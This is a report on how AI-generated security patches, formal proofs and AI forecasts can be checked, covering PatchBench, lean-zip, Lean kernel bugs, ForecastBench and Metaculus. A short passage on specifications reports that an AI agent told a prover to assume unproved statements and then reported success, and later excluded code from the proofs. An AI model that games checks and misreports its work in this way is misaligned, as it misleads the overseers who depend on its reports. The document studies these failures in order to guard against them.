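The 94.2% could still be correct, because a fault may be real even if curl's maintainers reject the report. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that they treat a fault as "just a bug" if it poses no security risk or one too small to count as low. The outside firms asked whether bugs were real, whereas curl asked whether a batch of mostly minor findings deserved to count as vulnerabilities. Curl's question is more useful to a project deciding whether to sign up for such a service, although 25 decisions at one well-tested project are limited evidence.

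### Checking a patch

*SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated repair, calls a patch "plausible" if it has passed a security check but may not fix the flaw. A thorough check has five steps.

1. Run the original trigger again and confirm that it no longer works.
2. Run the project's existing tests, which show whether the patch has broken anything the developers thought to test.
3. Try variants of the attack. A fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of altered inputs, can derive them from the original trigger.
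4. Compare the program's output on normal inputs with what it should be.
5. Have someone who knows the code read the patch and judge whether it removes the cause of the flaw and preserves what the program is meant to do.

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows why the first step is not enough. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent repaired it. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions, which a component called the virtual machine then carries out. The compiler stores a function call's arguments separately if there are up to 14, and packs them into an array if there are 15 or more. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which arrangement to expect.

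In some assignments, a keyword argument and the value being assigned take two of the places, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler used 14 instead. With 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler left everything unpacked, but the virtual machine counted 15 and expected an array. It treated an ordinary value as an array's address, read memory it should not have, and crashed.

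The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The AI agent left the compiler unchanged and added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. The patch passed because the original trigger no longer worked. But other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way without the new check, and a similar assignment to part of an array, rather than part of a string, still caused an illegal read. Trying variants of the original trigger would have exposed this.

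The patch also left a fault that causes no crash. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new test, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong arguments. A sanitizer does not report this error, but a comparison of outputs could catch it, as could a reviewer who asked why the arguments were unpacked at all.

Agents often make this kind of mistake. A crash report lists the functions that were active when the program failed, and an agent may patch one of them even when the fix belongs elsewhere. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 flaws that developers had fixed in functions outside that list. For 64% of them, OpenAI's Codex agent changed a listed function and still passed the trigger test. The agent could rerun the trigger while it worked, so that was the only test it could aim for.

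### How often wrong patches pass

The AI Cyber Challenge gives one estimate of how often patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two baseline agents the triggering inputs and crash reports for its 63 flaws. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still built, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

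Some of these patches had the same weakness as the mruby one. Others stopped the attack but changed what the program did. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and a patch to a file-compression library rewrote links inside archives when it only needed to check them. For programs that got stuck in an endless loop, agents often just capped the number of repetitions. One patch removed a line that freed memory, which caused a leak.

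The expert review took about one person-week for each agent. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 45 minutes for each patch that had passed the automatic checks. The AI usage for each of these patches cost $2 to $4, so the review was by far the larger expense.

The competition finalists' results show that better automatic checks help. About 84% of the winning team's submitted patches were correct, as were 79% of the second-place team's. The more accurate teams tested patches against several triggering inputs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. One team that fuzzed each patch for five minutes submitted no wrong patches, though it may also have submitted patches only for easier flaws. Two other teams were right less than a third of the time, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two challenges.

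PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2026, tests newer agents with stricter checks. It uses 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches nearly copied the developers' published fixes, so the researchers moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code. They also chose only vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. That makes PatchBench a good test of whether an agent finds the cause, but agents probably fail on it more often than they would on ordinary vulnerabilities.

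For each flaw, the researchers wrote or corrected a reference patch by hand. They then ran two kinds of fuzzer for ten minutes each to collect inputs that triggered the same flaw and inputs that should work normally. An agent's patch had to stop all the triggering inputs, cause no memory errors on the normal ones, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output as the reference version.

Across 11 agents, 83.1% of attempts stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. The table shows the cumulative effect of the checks for the best agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

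| Checks applied | Attempts that pass | Share of passes that the full set of checks rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 97.2% | 39% |
| Original trigger and variants | 81.7% | 28% |
| Everything except the comparison of outputs | 67.7% | 13% |
| Everything | 59.2% | – |

Rerunning the original trigger caught only about 7% of this agent's failed attempts. Raising the agent's spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

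To measure what the output comparison contributed, they removed it and kept every other check. The agents' average success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points to 53.4%, so about 15% of the patches accepted without the comparison would have been wrong. They also read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison. None had fixed the flaw, so for Codex at least, the comparison wasn't rejecting good patches over harmless differences.

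When the researchers reviewed Codex patches that had passed the full set of checks, they found that 7.1% still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place. Fuzzing covers only some of the paths through a program, and these patches had side effects that none of the test inputs triggered.

A maintainer with a new flaw also has no reference patch to compare with. The best substitute is the program before the repair, but a correct patch may change that program's output on purpose. For example, the proper mruby fix changes the result of calls that used to go wrong without crashing, so an automatic comparison would flag it. Someone who understands the program has to decide which differences are intended.

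## Showing that software has no remaining vulnerabilities

People who buy and run software usually want to know whether any flaws remain after a good patch removes one. A single input that makes a program do harm proves that a flaw exists, but proving that there are none requires showing that no possible input does harm.

Confirming one flaw is far easier than ruling out all others, even for small inputs. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved much of it correct in the proof assistant Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later experiment in which a 156-byte file crashed lean-zip. Anyone can confirm the flaw by opening that file in lean-zip. But there are more than 10^375 possible files of that length, so nobody can rule out further flaws by trying them all.

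Anyone claiming that software has no vulnerabilities also has to specify which harms the claim covers. A program that never misuses memory may still reveal a secret key through the time it takes to respond.

### Tests that find nothing

Suppose a program fails on a share *q* of the inputs it receives, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*qn*), which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. So after *n* passes and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, the bound is 0.1%. (Lijo's rule for auditing AI output uses the same calculation.)

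Passing tests is useful evidence about accidents, as long as the tests resemble ordinary use. It provides little evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. If one input in a billion is dangerous, ordinary users may never enter it, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time.

One flaw found in the lean-zip experiment shows how rare a dangerous input can be. To read data from a file, Lean's runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program uses) takes a length, adds 24 and reserves that many bytes of memory. lean-zip took the length from an eight-byte field in the file. If the field holds one of the 24 largest possible values, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program copies data into a block that is too small for it. An attacker who has read the code can choose one of these values and trigger the flaw on the first attempt, but a hundred million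 tests with random values in that field would have about one chance in eight billion of triggering it.

Fuzzers do much better than random testing because they try extreme values and concentrate on inputs that reach new parts of the program. But this means their inputs aren't a random sample of ordinary use, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reports that practitioners want to know what assurance they get from a fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) offers a partial answer by treating each new path through a program like a newly discovered species and estimating the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal another. In its example, a fuzzer had found no crashes after 24 hours but had found a new path seconds earlier, so it clearly had more to explore. After 100 hours, the estimated chance was about two in 100 million. Such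 an estimate helps a tester decide when to stop, but it covers only what that fuzzer is likely to find, and attackers may use a different one.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. The same method gives an estimate of how many flaws remain in a program. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another team, working independently, finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 50 are half of the total, which is therefore 100. In general, the estimate is

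*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two teams found and *m* is the number they share. Together the teams found 70 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain.

The estimate is too low if the same flaws are hard for both teams to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. The first team finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 90% and 10%. The teams still find 40 and 50 flaws, but the expected overlap is now 32. The formula then gives a total of 62.5, which would leave only four or five flaws unfound, when 42 actually remain. Flaws that neither team could find have no effect on the estimate.

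AI systems seem to share some of these difficulties. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tested its system on 40 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, including 12 that most competing teams had missed. The system missed three of those 12, but only one of the other 28. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, every configuration of agents failed to reach the same five of the 24 known vulnerabilities. These samples are small, but they suggest that a buyer would learn more from a second search with a different method than from another run of a similar agent.

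Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams fail to match ten of their 20 shared flaws, the estimated total doubles to 200. Teams with different specialities, such as memory errors and login systems, may find almost none of the same flaws even if together they have found nearly all of them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects using the method with fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the searches are not independent. I would treat a large estimate of the remaining flaws as a reason to keep looking, but a small estimate should not reassure anyone.

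### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input at once, because it reasons about the code with symbols instead of particular values. For example, suppose a loop starts at position 0, moves forward one place at a time and reads a list only while its position is below the list's length. The loop can never read past the end, however long the list is.

To prove something about a program, someone first writes a specification. This usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. Verification software turns the code and specification into logical statements called proof obligations. If all of them hold, the program meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition.

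*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) gives an example from a Python library for drawing charts. The library sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification for the repair requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous box would pass.

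Proofs also differ in how much they establish. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, and proved 49,280 obligations about it. The agents proved that the code computes the right result for simpler components, such as hash functions and the AES cipher. For all the newer encryption schemes and communication protocols, they proved little more than the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. These proofs still rule out the kind of memory error behind many serious vulnerabilities.

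### A wrong or partial specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may not be what the client needed. One of Philipp's cases involved FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which comes in several sizes. It encodes a message as a list of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded because the proof obligations covered only run-time errors. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

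In the same project, an agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, and swapped two fields in the formula for its encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and connections appeared to open normally. The error appeared only when the software exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The specification did not give the order of the fields, so the proofs could not detect the swap.

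In both cases an ordinary test caught an error that the proof could not. Proofs can also catch errors that tests miss. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 real software issues, and its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of them. AI auditors then looked for inputs that those patches handled wrongly but the developers' fixes handled correctly. After the audit, only 58.2% of the issues still had an acceptable patch, so nearly a third of the patches that passed the tests were faulty. When the model had a correct formal specification to work from, almost all the patches that passed the tests also passed verification.

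### Code outside the proof

One of lean-zip's main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, this theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker is likely to send a file made some other way. Other theorems cover the compression format, but none covers the archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's headers and extracts its contents.

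In the kirancodes.me experiment, a Claude agent tested the library without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent would not know the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and more than 105 million executions, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two flaws elsewhere. The archive parser didn't check the size given in a file's header, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other flaw was the overflow in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every proof about lean-zip.

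For the verified code, the proofs are much stronger evidence than the 105 million clean fuzzing runs. Fuzzing was most useful for the parts the proofs left out, which can be extensive. Philipp's trusted base includes the compiler, the source of random numbers and the code that connects to the network. Tools tested whether the software leaks secrets through its timing, but the proofs didn't cover this.

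### Faults in the checker

The program that checks a proof can have bugs too. In Lean, a component called the kernel has to accept every step, and certain kinds of bug in the kernel would let someone "prove" a false statement.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. According to the same notes, Ramana Kumar found the other, which could make even comparator accept an invalid proof but was not present in nanoda, an independently written kernel.

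Kumar had published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian-links.exe.xyz) that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's current version had already fixed. The Lean team posted its own fix within an hour of the bug report. A second kernel is a good safeguard, but both kernels need to be up to date.

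Another bug affected compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled version sometimes gave a different answer from its logical definition. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The false proof is easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms (basic assumptions) behind any theorem, and the list for this one includes an extra axiom about compiled code.

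The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of how to check a very large proof. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean.

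Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project, a build that would have failed if the final theorem had used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. nanoda also accepted every step. The proof has since moved to Lean 4.33, which includes both of the July fixes.

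People can rely on this result without reading 13 million lines because the theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can see at once that it is the right one. Software rarely has such a short specification. To know that FrodoKEM or SSH is correct, someone has to compare a long technical standard with its formal version.

### Cheaper proofs and the shortage of good specifications

Formal proof used to take too much labor for most software. Two landmark projects, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, each took many person-years (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*). AI has quickly reduced the labor needed. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed six weeks to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while the AI agents needed about six hours of human supervision. That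 is a 40-fold reduction in human time, or about 20-fold after counting extra time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on one comparison, but even a much smaller reduction would make proofs practical for many more projects.

The work left for people has also changed. In the project that Klaus and colleagues describe, AI handled simple arithmetic and the program's branching, while people wrote the specifications and found the loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats). In Philipp's project, the agents also wrote the invariants. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs and mainly reviewed the specifications against the published standards.

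AI agents are not yet reliable at writing specifications. In SWE-Proof, giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate from 85% to about 95%. Asking it to write its own brought no improvement, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote from scratch passed an audit. Most of those that failed left out part of the behaviour that the issue required. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 programming-contest problems, and the best model wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of them. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that running the specifications on test cases had caught. The 56% in SWE-Proof may therefore be too high, because its auditors were also AI models, although they could run programs to test their objections.

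People also write bad specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks with specifications by human experts. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent proved 92.3% of its programs correct against the sound specifications. The English descriptions of 13 more tasks each had several reasonable readings, and proof software can't determine which one the client meant.

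Agents sometimes weaken a claim when they can't prove it. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the statements it could not prove, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, so Philipp could not ban them all, and a person had to review them.

Ma and colleagues use several checks that would help a reviewer. A specification for a repair should reject the unrepaired program. It should also reject most copies of the correct program that have had one small change made to them, such as replacing "at most" with "less than". Auditors can then try to write an incorrect program that satisfies the specification, and each one they find reveals a missing requirement.

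### What a buyer can ask a supplier to certify

No supplier can honestly certify that software has no vulnerabilities. A buyer can ask for narrower statements that someone else is able to check:

- **Coverage.** The supplier lists which parts of a particular version have proofs, what each proof establishes, and which parts have only tests.
- **Specifications.** Each formal specification comes with a plain-language version, the name of the person who compared it with the standard or the client's requirements, and the results of attempts to get wrong programs past it.
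- **Assumptions.** The supplier lists every axiom, every piece of code excluded from the proof, and the compilers, runtimes and other components in the trusted base.
- **A repeatable check.** The buyer receives everything needed to run the proof again. Lean's comparator, for example, lets a buyer name the theorems and the permitted axioms, and can run nanoda as a second kernel.
- **Searches.** For the parts without proofs, the supplier reports what the searchers tried, how much of the code they reached, what they found and how far their findings overlapped.

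The certificate should also say who will update the proofs when the software changes, because this can be a lot of work. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files had to be repaired individually, even though the theorem was the same. A full rebuild takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

An accurate certificate for lean-zip might have guaranteed that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte returns the original, provided that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly, and stated that no theorem covers the archive parser. A buyer who read it would have known to test the runtime and the parser, where both flaws were.

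## Scoring AI forecasts before and after events resolve

A buyer can test a patch the day it arrives but cannot score a forecast until it resolves, meaning the outcome is known. One result is very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, so judging a forecaster takes scores on hundreds of questions. Buyers who cannot wait that long have to rely on indirect checks that miss many errors.

### Scores that reward honesty

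The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *r*. The expected Brier score is

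*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *r* equals *q*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

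The share of questions on which a forecaster put the correct outcome above 50% is not a proper score, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can also favour an uninformative forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has the lower total Brier score (0.85 against 0.99).

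### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.16. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the worse forecaster gets the better score 30% of the time. The better forecaster's average lead is only 0.01, much smaller than the gap of 0.07 or 0.13 on a single question.

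The number of independent questions needed to detect a difference is roughly

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *g*)²,

where *g* is the true gap in average score and *s* is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between the two forecasters' scores. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If *s* is 0.2, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes (2.8 × 10)² = 784 questions. A gap of 0.01 takes four times as many.

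Real questions are seldom independent, since one election or war can affect dozens of them. If questions come in groups of ten whose score differences have a correlation of 0.1, the 784 becomes about 1,490. Correlation also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who expects a close election to affect many later questions. If the forecaster assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly, the score will be excellent half the time and terrible the other half. An honest forecaster, who averages over both possibilities, is less likely to finish first, so the top forecasters on a long leaderboard may be gamblers who got lucky.

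### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) on questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the price set by traders' bets serves as a probability.

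The human results come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains how ForecastBench compares them with AI systems that answered other questions. On market questions, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A result below zero means the forecaster beat the market.

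In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries on a preliminary leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

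In August, Dominus put Cassi's adjusted score on market questions at −0.0220 and the superforecasters' at −0.0173, though the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 resolved questions. Given the width of the two confidence intervals, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.035 or more, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

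### Objections to the parity claim

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*, which objects that ForecastBench compares a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate.

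ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty partly addresses this. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received a different mix of easy and hard market questions, and found that correcting for it moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The comparison also favours the humans in one way. As a reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member, so it is a demanding standard for a single model. This matters less for Cassi, whose system combines several models. The 2024 data don't show how well superforecasters would do now, working in teams and with AI help. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

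The objection about market prices is more serious. For each market question, ForecastBench gives models the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

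That test used the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price ForecastBench supplies. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also failed an easier test, scoring no better than they would have by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given that price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. When given it, they scored 68.1, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

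Access to market prices does not make the comparison with AI unfair, because the superforecasters saw the same prices and sometimes cited them in their reasoning. But it means the market score mostly measures how much a forecaster can improve on a good answer that someone else has supplied. Clients often have questions that no market covers. The baseline models' 51.5 is a discouraging sign for those questions, although specialised systems with search tools may do much better.

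Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should each be tested individually, which is a less strict test, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Both beat the market on this test (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017). Individual testing is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human reference, but too lenient for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard.

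Good Judgment also objects to the questions, saying that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a good database, whereas its clients ask about new geopolitical situations. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s. But on a single decision, 100% beats 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, so it would take a long series of decisions to show real skill.

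### Newer results from Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, who can confer with one another, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chooses a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, then uses a logarithmic score to compare the two teams' combined forecasts.

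The professionals beat the bots in each of the four tournaments between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, by 9 to 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, a lead too small to be statistically significant. A sample of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points, so it would probably have revealed a deficit like those of 2025 but could easily have missed a small one.

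The summer result, published on 1 December, was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points (*p* = 0.935). These results supersede Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin.

The best humans may still have an edge as individuals. Professionals took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with a bot maker, likened such contests to exhibition matches.

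The best AI forecasters are likely about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, based on the combined evidence from ForecastBench and Metaculus.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

A client can ask an AI system hundreds of related questions and see whether the answers obey the rules of probability. The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. A treaty can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2035, and a war that closes a shipping route can't be more likely than a war.

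If a system's forecasts break the rules of probability, at least one of them must be wrong, and this can be shown before any event resolves. Suppose a system gives an event a 40% chance and, when asked separately, gives a 70% chance that it will not happen. Changing the answers to 35% and 65% lowers the combined Brier score by 0.005, a small improvement, whether or not the event occurs. Software can run thousands of these checks without outcomes or expert judges.

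But passing consistency checks shows very little about accuracy. Giving an event a 35% chance of happening and a 65% chance of not happening is consistent, even if the event is almost certain. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win an election can also be consistent while being very overconfident. Once a developer targets consistency, the simplest way to improve it is to calculate all the answers from one estimate, which doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

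### Backtesting and leaked answers

In a backtest, an AI system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information that predates them. This gives a score immediately, but the answers can leak in several ways.

The choice of questions can give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a no could have resolved by 2025, and a model could infer the answer from the fact that it was being backtested that year. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for this reason. Other datasets draw their questions from later news reports, which can make them strangely specific. One such question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

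Date-limited searches also leak later information. A search for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search rankings reflect what has since become important. Searches for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute.

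The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Auditors often check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found this comparison misleading. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, even though they couldn't have memorised the answers. The likely explanation is that models know more about the world close to their cutoff.

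Even slight leakage can make a forecast score better than it should. Suppose that without leakage, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to the perfect 0 the model would get by knowing the answer.

Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training ended before the test period. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious under the simpler comparison.

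Researchers can also restrict what a model reads. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) backtested nine open models, all older than the test questions, on a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The models could search only what people had written before a chosen date. Search still improved the Brier scores of eight of them, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers favoured test questions for which the archive contained strong evidence for the answer that proved correct, which nobody can do before the outcome is known.

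A client should treat a backtest mainly as a way to reject bad systems. For a stronger test, the supplier can record forecasts on open questions, with a date it can't alter, and wait for the questions to resolve.

### Agreement between forecasters

If the question resolves too far in the future for that, a client can check whether strong forecasters agree. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, reports forecasts of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One AI system put the probability at 7%, in a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. Another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

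Agreement among the three forecasters is useful evidence that the first system did not misread the question or make a large mistake. It is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the three may have relied on the same articles and the same history of failed vaccines, and two AI systems may even run on the same model. Disagreement is often more informative, because it shows that at least one forecaster is wrong and gives the client a reason to ask for the assumptions behind each number.

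Agreement with a market price has the extra problem that a system can look up the price. A client who wants an independent opinion should withhold the price, or ask where the forecast differs from it and why.

### Rare, distant and unprecedented events

Most evidence for AI forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within months, often with no dramatic change. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved no, and Metaculus told its in-house bots in their standard instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice is sensible for such questions but may be harmful when a client wants to know whether something unprecedented will happen.

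Brier scores also give little weight to rare events. Suppose every disaster in a set has a 3% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 3% for each while another says 1%. The expected gap in their scores is only 0.0004, and detecting it would take about 2,300 independent questions. Yet a threefold difference in risk could change how much a government should spend on protection.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few direct tests of forecasts over several years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current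 trend. Median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, but showed no sign of outperforming the trend rule.

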